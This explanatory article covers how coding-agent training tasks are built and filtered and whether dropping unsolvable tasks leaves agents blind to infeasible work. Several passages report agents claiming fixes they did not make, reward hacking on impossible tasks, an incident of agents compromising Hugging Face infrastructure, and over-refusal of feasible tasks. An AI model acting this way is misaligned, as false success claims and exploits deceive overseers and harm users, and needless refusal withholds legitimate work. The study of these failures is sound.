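# Removing unsolvable tasks from the training data of AI agents, and whether agents then fail to recognize infeasible work

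## How agents are trained on checkable tasks, and which tasks are removed

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the output and decides what to do next, often for dozens of steps without human intervention. Agents gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. This requires many tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Developers usually remove tasks that fail a check that they were built correctly, as well as tasks that the model never solves.

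Both practices have good reasons behind them, but they leave a training set in which nearly every task can be done. Real users also ask for things that cannot be done, for example because a file is missing or two requirements conflict. An agent trained only on solvable tasks may never have had a chance to learn to notice such problems or tell the user about them.

### One task, from bug report to reward

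OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a bug report for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, as an example of a well-made task. A user found that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The report consists of a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, along with the error message, which shows that the function reads a variable named `kern` before it has a value.

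To turn the report into a task, developers put SymPy's code from before the repair into a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own files and installed packages. A computer can start the container afresh for every attempt. The developers also collect the tests that came with the original repair. The decisive test is a single line that requires `kernS` to return 2x/(x−1) for the text in the report. Other tests check that whatever worked before still works. The agent gets the report and the code but never sees the tests.

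The `kernS` task belongs to SWE-bench, a benchmark for measuring agents, and developers try to keep benchmark tasks out of their training data. But the collections they train on are built the same way. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how collections such as SWE-Gym pair a repository and a bug report with the tests from the code change that fixed the bug.

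Training on such a task is a loop, which *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes for coding agents. The system starts a fresh container. The harness, which is the prompts, tools and control software that turn a model into an agent, then gives the model the bug report. The model writes some text and specifies an action, such as searching the repository for `kernS`. The harness carries out the action and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent finishes or hits a limit. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Rollouts can be long. In *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one small model's rollouts on software tasks averaged more than 80 turns.

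The verifier for `kernS`, the set of hidden tests, then runs on the repository as the agent left it. The rollout earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so an agent that found the right function but made a mistake in the last edit gets the same reward as one that never opened the file.

In the last step, the system collects several rollouts of the same task (eight, in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues) and uses their rewards to update the model. It compares each rollout's reward with the group's average, and the difference, after some scaling, is called the advantage. The update makes the text that the model wrote in a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If three of eight attempts repair `kernS`, what the model wrote in those three becomes more probable and what it wrote in the other five becomes less probable.

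Methods of this type are called group-relative, and the best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens when all eight succeed. Both kinds of group are called zero-advantage groups, and Hou and colleagues call the kind in which every attempt fails an all-fail group.

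### Four reasons for a row of zeros

Suppose a model makes eight rollouts of a task and the verifier rejects all of them. The task's pass rate, the share of this model's rollouts that the verifier accepts, is zero, and the task counts as unsolved. "Unsolved" means only that the verifier has accepted no rollout so far, which can happen for at least four different reasons.

A task may be infeasible, meaning that no agent could properly complete it with the information, tools and environment given. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Removing a tool can also make a task infeasible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a method that creates infeasible tasks this way, by removing a tool that the successful attempts of several different agents had in common. The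 `kernS` task would become infeasible if the agent could read SymPy's files but not write to them.

A task may be underspecified, meaning that the verifier requires a particular choice that the description leaves open. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the bug report describes a setting called `copy` as having no effect, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording. According to OpenAI, the project's developers settled on that wording only in a later discussion, which the agent can't see. The tests can also cover whole pieces of work that the description omits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes another SymPy task in which the original fix addressed three bug reports and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives only one.

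The environment may be broken. If the container that runs the tests lacks a package SymPy needs, the tests for `kernS` crash before they reach the function, so even a correct repair fails.

The task may also just be too hard. A small model might fail eight times to find the cause of the `kernS` crash, while a larger one would fix it on the first attempt. This kind of difficulty depends on both the task and the model and can disappear with further training, whereas infeasibility does not depend on the model. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between what a task permits and what an agent succeeds in doing.

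These situations look identical in the reward log. A training system can filter out some accidents. Du and colleagues, for example, give zero weight to rollouts that fail because of infrastructure or execution errors, so a crashed container does not count against the model. But a fault in the task itself can show up as an ordinary failed test, which the log records as an ordinary zero. The log also does not separate good conduct from bad. The agent that cannot write to SymPy's files may stop and explain that it cannot make the change, or it may announce that the bug is fixed. The verifier finds the old code in the repository in both cases and gives both rollouts 0.

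Telling these situations apart therefore requires information besides the reward. The AI company Reflection AI used other models for this when it trained its model Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), these "task-health judges" examined groups with no successful rollout and assessed whether the cause was genuine difficulty, an underspecified requirement, a broken environment or a grading failure. These categories differ slightly from the ones above. The company mentions impossible questions elsewhere, among the reasons a task can look harder than it is. A grading failure could belong to either of two categories above, depending on whether the tests are stricter than the task description or erratic.

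The boundaries between these categories are a matter of convention. Chen and colleagues class tasks with conflicting or insufficient requirements as infeasible because no completion would be warranted. Keeping underspecified tasks separate is useful, though, because some of them can be fixed by adding a sentence. That would not help with a task that requires six records that never existed. But Zhang and colleagues report that their model never solved a task from Moto, a Python software project, until they added a single sentence to the bug report.

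### Two filters

A validation filter examines the task itself before any training. In the main check, developers run the verifier on the unrepaired code, where it must fail, and then on a reference solution (a known correct answer, such as the project's own repair), where it must pass. For `kernS`, the hidden test must crash on the old SymPy and succeed on the repaired one. The model to be trained is not involved. Some developers also review the description and the tests. Reflection AI had model judges check, among other things, whether an agent could work out every tested requirement from what it was allowed to see.

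A pass-rate filter selects tasks by the results of attempts, without examining the tasks themselves. It drops tasks with a measured pass rate of zero, and often those at 100 per cent too. It can be applied before training, using trial rollouts. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), developers ran the model Qwen3.5-9B four times on every candidate coding task, removed the tasks it solved every time and kept those with mixed results. The filter can also be applied during training. The system in *SWE-MILE* (2026) generates a group of rollouts and uses the verifier's outcomes to discard uninformative groups before it computes any advantages. It then samples the discarded tasks again a limited number of times, with more retries for difficult tasks. A task discarded during training can therefore come up again when the model has improved, whereas filtering before training removes it permanently.

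Many developers use both filters, starting with validation. In *ProgAgent* (2026), which concerns tool-using agents, a separate agent writes and runs its own solution to each candidate task to check that the instruction, tools, environment and verifier agree with one another. Faulty tasks are repaired and checked again. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then attempts every task eight times at each of four sizes, and a task is kept only if its pass rate is above zero and below 80 per cent at every size. Reflection AI worked on a far larger scale, cutting a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million, and kept removing tasks as training runs exposed new faults.

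The two filters overlap, but they do not catch the same things:

| Why every rollout fails | Validation by running the reference solution | Pass-rate filter |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible task | Drops tasks that have no solution at all, but can miss a tool that only the agent lacks | Drops it |
| Underspecified task | Keeps it, because the reference solution makes the choice that the tests expect | Drops it, unless some rollout happens to make the same choice |
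| Broken environment | Drops it if the fault also stops the reference solution | Drops it if the fault stops every rollout |
| Too-hard task | Keeps it | Drops it, although a better model might solve it |

A task built from a real repair comes with proof that a solution exists, so a collection of such tasks contains few impossible ones even before filtering. But the proof covers only the code, not the agent's tools. A script that applies the reference repair to `kernS` can write to the files even if the agent's own tools cannot. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that, for underspecified tasks, the usual check shows that the reward is attainable, but not that every correct solution will receive it. They also observe that a pass-rate filter works without anyone looking at the tests. It removes impossible tasks and promising but difficult ones by the same rule, without distinguishing between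 them.

### The question, and five answers to it

Does an agent trained only on solvable tasks learn to recognize unsolvable ones and report them? It may do the first without the second, identifying the obstacle but continuing anyway. When a task is infeasible, the agent should give an infeasibility report, which states that the task cannot be completed and why, instead of claiming a solution. It can err by continuing with an infeasible task instead of stopping or reporting (false continuation), or by declaring a feasible task infeasible (over-refusal). Any remedy for one error has to be checked for the other, because an agent that refused every task would avoid false continuation but would also refuse every feasible task.

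False continuation may only waste computing time, but it can also lead to reward hacking, in which an agent obtains the reward without doing the work that the task was meant to require. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that impossible tasks are a good place to look for reward hacking, because an agent can succeed at them only through unintended shortcuts. The paper cites a case outside the laboratory, the 2026 incident in which AI agents compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's investigation lists persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the contributing patterns. This is a reason to worry about such persistence, but it does not establish that filtered training data caused it. Agents might persist for many other reasons.

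Researchers and developers have given five answers to the question of what to do with tasks that nobody has solved, and a developer can combine several of them:

- Drop what no attempt solves, because a group of failures gives a group-relative method nothing to learn from and costs as much computation as any other.
- Admit only validated tasks, so that a zero in the log reflects the agent's work and not a fault in the task.
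- Make unsolved tasks learnable, for instance by the method of Hou and colleagues, in which a stronger model supplies a short stretch of work in the middle of a failed rollout and the model in training takes over from there.
- Add infeasible tasks on purpose and reward the agent for a correct report.
- Leave the model's weights alone and change the harness, as Chen and colleagues do when they search for prompts, control flow and stopping rules under which an agent acts on the obstacles it has found.

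## The case for dropping tasks that no attempt solves

The case for the pass-rate filter is mostly about using compute efficiently. A group of attempts that all fail takes as much compute as any other group but provides no learning signal to a group-relative method, so a developer with a fixed compute budget would do better to use it on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

### Why a row of zeros teaches nothing

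The simplest form of reinforcement learning for a language model makes the text of each rollout more probable in proportion to its reward. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe the weakness of this rule: rewards fluctuate widely from one attempt to the next, so the updates are noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward that the model gets on this task on average. A baseline that does not depend on the rollout in question leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy. Older methods train a second neural network, typically as large as the model itself, to supply the estimate. GRPO does without this network and uses the mean reward of the group. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

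advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a group of eight rollouts where two pass, the mean reward is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives each pass an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure one of about −0.58. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards each successful rollout and more weakly away from each failed one.

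If none of the eight rollouts passes, the numerator is 0 for each one. The standard deviation is also 0, so developers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as 0. The update multiplies each rollout's contribution by its advantage, so the group adds nothing to the update.

Punishing failure more severely does not help. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of 0, but eight failed attempts then have a mean reward of −1, and each one's difference from the mean is still zero. The problem also arises without groups. Xu and Ding compare the reward for each attempt with a running estimate of the task's pass rate, based on earlier attempts. If the model has never solved the task, this estimate is close to zero, so the difference between it and the reward for another failure is also close to zero.

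### Discarding and refilling

*DAPO* is a training recipe from the company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, published in March 2025. Its experiments concern competition mathematics, without tools, but developers of agents have since borrowed its filter, which it calls dynamic sampling. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems and have the model write 16 answers to each.
2. Check the answers, and discard every group in which all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong.
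3. Put the remaining groups into a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not yet full, draw more problems and repeat. A full batch in the experiments is 512 problems.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

Refilling the batch in the fourth step matters as much as discarding groups. If 200 of 512 groups have zero advantage, only 312 problems contribute to the update, which makes it noisier. Dynamic sampling keeps the number of contributing problems constant.

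Yu and colleagues argue for this almost entirely from problems that the model has already mastered. They observed that the share of problems with all 16 answers correct kept growing during training, leaving fewer useful problems in each batch. They exclude groups with no correct answer by the same rule, without a separate argument. The algebra is the same for both kinds of group, but the share of problems with no correct answer would presumably shrink as the model improves.

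Plain GRPO brought the model Qwen2.5-32B to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Yu and colleagues then added five techniques one after another. The first four raised the score to 42 per cent, and the last, dynamic sampling, raised it to 50, the largest gain from any single step. Dynamic sampling also made training somewhat faster overall, because the model needed fewer updates, although each update required more rollouts. But the experiment does not show how dynamic sampling would have performed without the other four techniques. Because dynamic sampling removes both mastered and never-solved problems, the experiment also cannot show how much of the eight-point gain came from dropping the never-solved ones.

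### Why pass rates near one half are attractive

The argument for dropping tasks that teach nothing extends to tasks that teach little. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for rollouts of equal length, the square of the update's size is at most p(1 − p) times a term for how much the successes and failures differ, where p is the share of rollouts in the group that pass. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a 0-or-1 reward, and it is largest when half the rollouts pass. The limit on the update's size falls slowly as fewer rollouts pass. With one pass in eight, the update can still be about two thirds as large as with four, and it drops to zero only when none pass.

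Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same product, p(1 − p), in a different way. In their setting, training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They measure how much there is to learn from a task by how far the best model under this trade-off differs from the starting model on that task. They calculate that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the task's pass rate. This lower bound is zero when the pass rate is 0 or 1 and largest when it is one half.

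The result is secure for pass rates of 0 and 1, but less so for the peak at one half. The formula is an approximation that works for large β and is not a general lower bound. The exact expression, which Bae and colleagues also give, peaks at a pass rate of about 0.1 when β = 0.1. Their measure therefore favours fairly hard tasks over medium ones when the penalty is weak, and *DAPO* removes the penalty altogether.

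Their experiments are more informative, because they filter the two ends separately. Bae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Problems kept during training | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.2 |
| All problems | 26.3 |
| All except those with pass rate 0 | 24.9 |
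| All except those with pass rate 1 | 24.2 |
| All except those with pass rate 0 or 1 | 27.3 |
| Only those with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |

Dropping only the never-solved problems gave a lower score than dropping nothing. This counts against the view that such problems are useless for training, but it hardly shows that removing them does harm, because the differences are small and the benchmarks are coarse. On AIME, a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points and the five-benchmark average by 0.7. The clearest gain comes from training on only the narrow band in the middle, which also excludes many problems that the model sometimes solves. Bae and colleagues argue that training works best when it rewards good attempts and penalizes bad ones in similar measure, and they attribute the pattern to this. With a 7-billion-parameter model the order was the same but the gains were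 smaller, from 39.6 per cent without a filter to 39.9 with both ends removed and 41.8 with the middle band.

The timing of the filtering also matters, because a task of medium difficulty at the start of training may be easy halfway through. Bae and colleagues compared filtering before training (offline) with filtering during it (online), keeping tasks with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 in both versions. The online filter reached 29.8 per cent. The offline filter reached 28.4 per cent when it used a larger model to measure difficulty, but only 26.3 per cent when it used the starting model, which is no better than using no filter.

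### What it costs to look for a success

The filter has to find out which tasks are useless, and an online filter does this by attempting them. Xu and Ding calculate how many attempts at a single task a trainer needs, on average, to see at least one success and one failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the first attempt succeeds, the trainer needs another 1/(1 − p) attempts on average to see a failure. If the first attempt fails, the trainer needs another 1/p to see a success. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

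expected number of attempts = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

The expected number of attempts needed to get both a success and a failure is 3 for a task with a pass rate of 0.5, about 10.1 at a pass rate of 0.1, and about 100 at 0.01. If the pass rate is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

This formula describes a trainer who keeps trying one task, although Xu and Ding present it as the compute needed for *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling. *DAPO* instead moves to another task after one group of rollouts. It discards the group if every rollout ends the same way, which for groups of eight has probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.1 that is 43 per cent, so a trainer working through tasks of this difficulty generates about 14 rollouts for every 8 that it uses. At p = 0.01 it generates more than 100. The single-task formula therefore overstates the compute *DAPO* needs for moderately hard tasks, but on either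 calculation, finding a success on very hard tasks takes many rollouts.

Such groups are common. When Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, allowing it to run Python code, the share of rollouts in zero-advantage groups rose from roughly 60 per cent to over 80 per cent. In mathematics runs by Zhang, Han and colleagues, more than 35 per cent of problems received no correct answer. At that rate, a trainer must attempt about 1.5 times as many problems as the batch holds to fill it with problems that have at least one success.

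*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing time needed to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 1,000 updates. Plain GRPO took 528 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and reached an average score of 37.9 per cent. *DAPO*, which uses dynamic sampling, reached 39.8 per cent but took 905 GPU-hours. These figures strengthen the case for avoiding unsolved tasks. They also show a weakness in dynamic sampling, which identifies a useless group of attempts only after generating it.

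Their own method, DEPO, trains a small language model alongside the main one to predict the pass rate from the text of the problem. The main model attempts only problems with a predicted rate between 0.2 and 0.8. DEPO took 530 GPU-hours, 41 per cent fewer than DAPO, and scored 39.4. This is compatible with the finding by Yu and colleagues that dynamic sampling adds little time overall, because they measured how long a model took to reach a given score. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of updates, so their comparison leaves out the time a method saves by needing fewer updates. DEPO's advantage depends on the model and the data: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems improved by only 0.3 points over GRPO.

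Xu and Ding, who also criticize dynamic sampling, draw tasks at random but give more weight to those with a pass rate near one half. Under their default setting, a task with an estimated pass rate of zero keeps one eleventh of the maximum weight, so it still appears occasionally in training. Their method has no groups, so it also avoids waiting for the slowest rollout in each group. That matters for agents, whose rollouts vary greatly in length. However, the reported speed-up of 4.35 times comes from a simulation, not agent training. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 3.4 points when scored on the model's most frequent answer out of 32. The average score of a single answer barely differed, at 56.0 against 55.7 per cent.

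Zhang, Han and colleagues instead put extra effort into unsolved problems. Their method, AERO, makes eight attempts at every problem and then more at those without a success, stopping at the first correct answer. It saves computation elsewhere, mainly by using fewer rollouts in each update. For the same total number of rollouts, it needed about 48 per cent less training computation than GRPO, and the model's scores were equal or slightly better. Avoiding waste therefore requires limiting the computation used on unsolved tasks, but not necessarily dropping them. There are also several ways for a model to learn something from a group of attempts that all failed.

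Zhang, Han and colleagues also compared two versions of GRPO at successive points in training and found that the version with more problems on which every attempt failed tended to have the lower test score, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that such problems hold a model back, because a model that is worse at mathematics will fail every attempt on more problems whether or not those failures affect its training.

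### The filter in agent training

A wasted group uses more compute when agent rollouts are long, and agent developers have adopted the same rule. *DSPO* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents over several turns. A rollout earns 1 if its final answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Each batch is filled by dynamic sampling, which drops tasks that are solved every time and tasks that are never solved. Without this filter, reward levelled off at a lower value during training. As in *DAPO*, the comparison does not separate the effect of dropping unsolved tasks from the effect of dropping tasks that are always solved.

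In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn to call software tools correctly. Only about 20 per cent of their tasks gave any learning signal at a given time. They had already cut their single-turn tasks from 63,000 to 2,300, partly by removing those that were too easy or too hard for the model. Yet they consider filtering tasks only once, before training, unreliable, because tasks start and stop giving a learning signal as the model changes.

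Liu and colleagues' own addition to the training loop skips tasks that the model solved in every rollout of the previous pass or passes through the data, but not tasks that it failed every time. They justify the skipping by showing that once the model had solved a task in all its rollouts, the chance that it would do so again the next time exceeded 80 per cent for most of the training on single-turn tasks, and 90 per cent on multi-turn ones. They offer no such measurement for tasks that failed every time. It is reasonable to treat the two groups differently, because the model has little left to learn from a task it has mastered but may soon learn to solve one it has failed.

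Reflection AI considers a task suitable for Beam only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for training a particular model. A task is too hard if all or most rewards in a group are zero, and too easy if all or most are full. The company also warns against tasks that look hard for the wrong reason, such as a website the agent cannot reach or an overly strict memory limit.

Reflection AI uses two stages to test whether command-line tasks for agents are solvable. It first runs the usual validation check five times. The reference solution must earn the full reward in every run, and a script that does nothing must earn zero. The company considers this insufficient because the reference solution may take a route that no agent would find, which would hide faults in the environment. It therefore has agents attempt the tasks and discards any task that a strong model fails to solve within k attempts.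 It does not disclose k.

Unlike a pass-rate filter based on the model in training, this rule keeps a task far beyond Beam's current ability if some stronger model solves it. Failure by a strong model is also better evidence that the task is faulty than failure by a weak one, since a strong model is less likely to fail for lack of skill. The rule therefore serves partly as a check on task quality.

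Another reason to remove impossible tasks, besides saving computation, is that they invite reward hacking, as Reflection AI also notes. The advantage formula shows how training could reinforce it. An infeasible task has no effect on the model as long as every rollout fails. But if one rollout in eight fools the verifier, it receives an advantage of about +2.65, more than either success in the earlier example with two passes. The harder the task, the more strongly the update favours the rare rewarded attempt, whether or not it did the work.

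Dynamic sampling does not prevent this, because a group with one fraudulent pass has mixed results and the filter keeps it. Only removing the task beforehand prevents the problem, and the developer must still check that the passes are genuine. Reflection AI used a model to look for reward hacking in successful rollouts, and discarded every task that an agent instructed to cheat could exploit.

A permanent filter also removes good tasks. Reflection AI acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible or badly specified, and defends its rule as practical. The fewer attempts the model gets, the more good tasks are lost. If a model solves a task one time in ten, eight attempts will all fail 43 per cent of the time, and four attempts, the number that *Agent Lightning* used, will all fail 66 per cent of the time. If it solves the task one time in a hundred, even a hundred attempts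 will all fail more than a third of the time. The loss matters because models change a lot during training. At the start of Beam's training, the model reliably solved about 10 per cent of its competitive programming problems, and by the end it solved about 70 per cent.

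## The case for admitting only coding tasks proved solvable by execution

Running a known solution can show that a task is solvable, even when a model's failures leave that uncertain. Developers who build coding tasks from the history of real software already have a known solution, the change somebody made, and a validation filter can run it before training starts.

### From a code change to a training task

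Coding tasks are usually built from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that its maintainers can review and merge. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (*SWE-rebench V2*, 2026) turned pull requests into more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages. They looked for merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and also added or changed tests. For each one, they took the repository as it stood before the change and split the change by file name. Files whose names contain "test" or a similar word became the test patch, which supplies the verifier. The remaining files became the solution patch, which serves as the reference solution.

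Building the container is harder, because each project needs particular versions of its language and packages. Badertdinov and colleagues use an agent that tries to install the project, reads the errors and revises its installation script until the test suite runs. They do this once per repository, using the version from its most recent task, and reuse the script for older tasks. Small omissions in the script can make a correct repair look wrong. In a C++ project, for example, the tests run a compiled program, so if the script doesn't recompile the code after a repair, the tests will run the old, faulty program.

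The task also needs a description. Badertdinov and colleagues use the text of the original issue for their main collection. Poolside starts from commits (saved changes to a repository) and takes the problem statement from the commit itself (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). The KwaiKAT team considers such texts unreliable because they are often vague or do not match the change that the project finally merged (*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). The team therefore uses the solution and the tests to generate a new description, which states the problem, the required behaviour, and the names and interfaces that a solution must match. A description based on the solution may give the solution away. Badertdinov and colleagues generate descriptions in a similar way for another 120,000 tasks, built from pull requests without a linked issue, and filter out suspected leaks.

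Finally, Reflection AI and the KwaiKAT team delete commit history from the container if an agent could find the repair in it. The KwaiKAT team also installs any dependency updates that the original change included, unless they are part of the programming challenge. The aim is to keep agents working on code instead of setup, but this also prevents some infeasible tasks, because an agent without network access could not download the packages.

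### The proof that a solution exists

Badertdinov and colleagues run the project's full test suite twice, first on the old code with the test patch added, and then with the solution patch also added. A test that fails in the first run and passes in the second is a fail-to-pass test, which shows whether an agent has made the requested change. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which shows whether the agent has broken something that worked before. In the `kernS` task, the one-line test for "(2*x)/(x-1)" is fail-to-pass, and the tests of SymPy's existing behaviour are pass-to-pass. Badertdinov and colleagues keep a task only if it has at least one fail-to-pass test.

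Poolside similarly requires that the reference solution pass the tests and that an empty solution, which leaves the repository untouched, fail them. Without the second requirement, an agent could earn the full reward by doing nothing. An agent that attempted the change and broke something would score lower, so training would make doing nothing more likely.

A test failure on the old code is evidence of the reported defect only if the project otherwise works. Before adding the new tests, the CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, therefore makes an extra check that the original project runs. A pass can also be misleading because, as the KwaiKAT team points out, a test command can finish without an error even though it never ran the intended tests. The team reads the test framework's own report and accepts an environment only if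 the report includes more than 90 per cent of the expected tests and their results are the same across runs.

Reflection AI had agents build the software tasks for Beam. An agent starts from the repository as it was before the change and reads the source patch, the test patch, the dependency lists and the project's configuration for automated builds. It then writes the installation steps and a verifier, runs them and revises both until they work. The company independently runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass checks, then repeats them through the same path as a training rollout. The system extracts the reference solution as a patch, applies it in a separate container and grades it under the resource limits used in training. This can catch a task whose reference solution works where the agent built it but runs out of memory in training.

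### How many candidates survive

The first open collections of this kind differed in how much they relied on human work. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes SWE-Gym as the first to build training environments for software agents, using real GitHub issues and executable tests. SWE-rebench, the forerunner of SWE-rebench V2, automated the construction for Python projects. R2E-Gym worked from commits instead of human-written issues and generated the descriptions and, where necessary, the tests. SWE-smith created new bugs in working code.

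Badertdinov and colleagues report the size of their collection after each stage:

| Stage | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| With tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| With tests and a linked issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| From repositories that meet the selection criteria | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Tests run and at least one is fail-to-pass | 41,349 | 4,006 |
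| Issue text judged clear enough | 32,079 | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 becomes a task. Most of the others are removed early because they have no tests or no linked issue, which is unrelated to whether anyone could solve them. The execution stage then keeps only 7 per cent of the pull requests that reach it.

Many of the other 93 per cent of tasks probably had sound solutions, but the agent that installs projects would have needed more than one attempt to set them up. To limit the cost, Badertdinov and colleagues allowed it only one attempt per repository in the main run. It succeeded for only about 20 per cent of repositories, and each failure removed every task from that repository. They also tested the installation step on 103 tasks from different repositories for which a working manual setup existed. The best version of their agent reproduced the manual result for 27 per cent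 of the tasks in one attempt, and for 63 per cent when it had ten attempts.

The KwaiKAT team faced the same bottleneck and gave its agent ready-made templates and a library of configurations that had worked for other projects. This raised the share of successful builds from 16.5 to 57.2 per cent and produced over 100,000 environments in 12 languages. A gain this large from better tools confirms that the number of discarded candidates depends heavily on the builder's skill.

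Poolside kept between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks from about 236,000 commits, or roughly 13 to 25 per cent. Filters for repository popularity and code quality also removed commits, as did a limit of one task per repository in some versions, so the share that failed the execution check is unknown. After selecting for both good tasks and good rollouts, the CodeArts team trained on 752 examples in Python, 391 in Java and 924 in ArkTS, a language for Huawei's HarmonyOS.

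Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Universe*, invent command-line tasks instead of deriving them from past changes. A language model proposes a task, and other agents research it and build the container. One agent then writes the tests while another writes a solution without seeing them. The tests must fail before the solution is applied and pass afterwards. Only 33.6 per cent of the candidates pass all the filters. Because the invented tasks have no historical repair, the proof of solvability depends on an agent's success, so the filters also remove sound tasks that the solution agent cannot solve.

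Reflection AI drew on its own pipeline, vendors and open collections, including SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench V2. The company reports that existing open environments needed extensive further filtering for quality and difficulty before they were suitable for large-scale training of a strong model. A developer training at that scale still has to filter tasks that have passed an execution check.

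### Tasks made by removing or breaking code

A developer can also create a task by removing part of a working program. The original code is then a solution by construction, and the developer does not have to find a suitable pull request.

For Beam, Reflection AI had an agent study a repository, choose a substantial feature and delete it along with its tests. The new task was to restore the deleted behaviour with any implementation, and hidden tests checked the result. The remaining tests had to pass after the deletion, while the hidden tests had to fail without the feature and pass once the original code was restored. The main danger is that a copy of the deleted code survives in the container, for instance in a compiled file. The company therefore rebuilt such files, searched for leftovers and had other agents try to recover the code and pass the tests with it.

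Bug injection works similarly on a smaller scale. SWE-smith changes working code and keeps the changes that make previously passing tests fail. Zhu and colleagues also have models generate the software projects themselves, including the tests. To create a repair task, a model writes a bug report for a working project and an agent introduces the bug it describes. A failing test confirms the bug, and undoing the change is a known solution. Badertdinov and colleagues object that synthetic tasks may lack the noise and ambiguity of real bug reports. The easier it is to guarantee that a task is solvable, the less it may resemble the requests an agent will later get from real users.

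In *SWE-Nexus*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark by deleting working code. They record which functions a test file calls when it runs, then replace the bodies of those functions with empty stand-ins. They keep the task if every test passes on the original code and at least one fails on the altered version. They also merge these tasks into larger ones, each covering up to nine test files, and repeat the check on every file. The original code solves all 600 tasks in the benchmark, and the paper's results show that provably solvable tasks can still be very hard.

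Yu and colleagues class 231 of the tasks as hard because of the number of test files or the amount of code to restore. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved none of them in four attempts at each, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 23 per cent under the same conditions. A pass-rate filter based on DeepSeek-V3.2 would have dropped all 231, including some fifty that Claude Opus 4.8 can solve. If a task has been proved solvable, a developer knows that the missing code can be written. The description could still be inadequate, but a model's repeated failures then mostly reflect how hard the task is for that model.

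### Why developers want the proof

In this kind of training, the verifier's result is almost the only evidence of whether a rollout was good, so when the verifier is wrong, the model learns the wrong thing. Reflection AI defines a high-quality task as one with no noise in its rewards.

A faulty verifier can penalize correct work. Badertdinov and colleagues found tests that require a particular name for a function or other piece of code, although the issue never mentions that name. Suppose four of eight rollouts fix such a bug, but only two happen to use the expected name. GRPO gives the other two an advantage of about −0.58, the same as the four that failed, and the update makes their correct work less probable.

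Tests can also reward wrong work. If they cover only half of a request, an agent that does only that half earns the full reward. Reflection AI uses a model-based judge to look for such gaps. Before the judge sees the hidden tests, it lists the requirements it can find in the description and the repository. It then checks whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to write incomplete solutions that pass.

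The third concern is time. In Beam's training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2 per cent took more than an hour. About one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. A group of eight median rollouts takes more than an hour and a half of agent time, all of it wasted if the task's tests are broken. Running the tests on the reference solution beforehand usually takes much less time, and each task needs to be checked only once.

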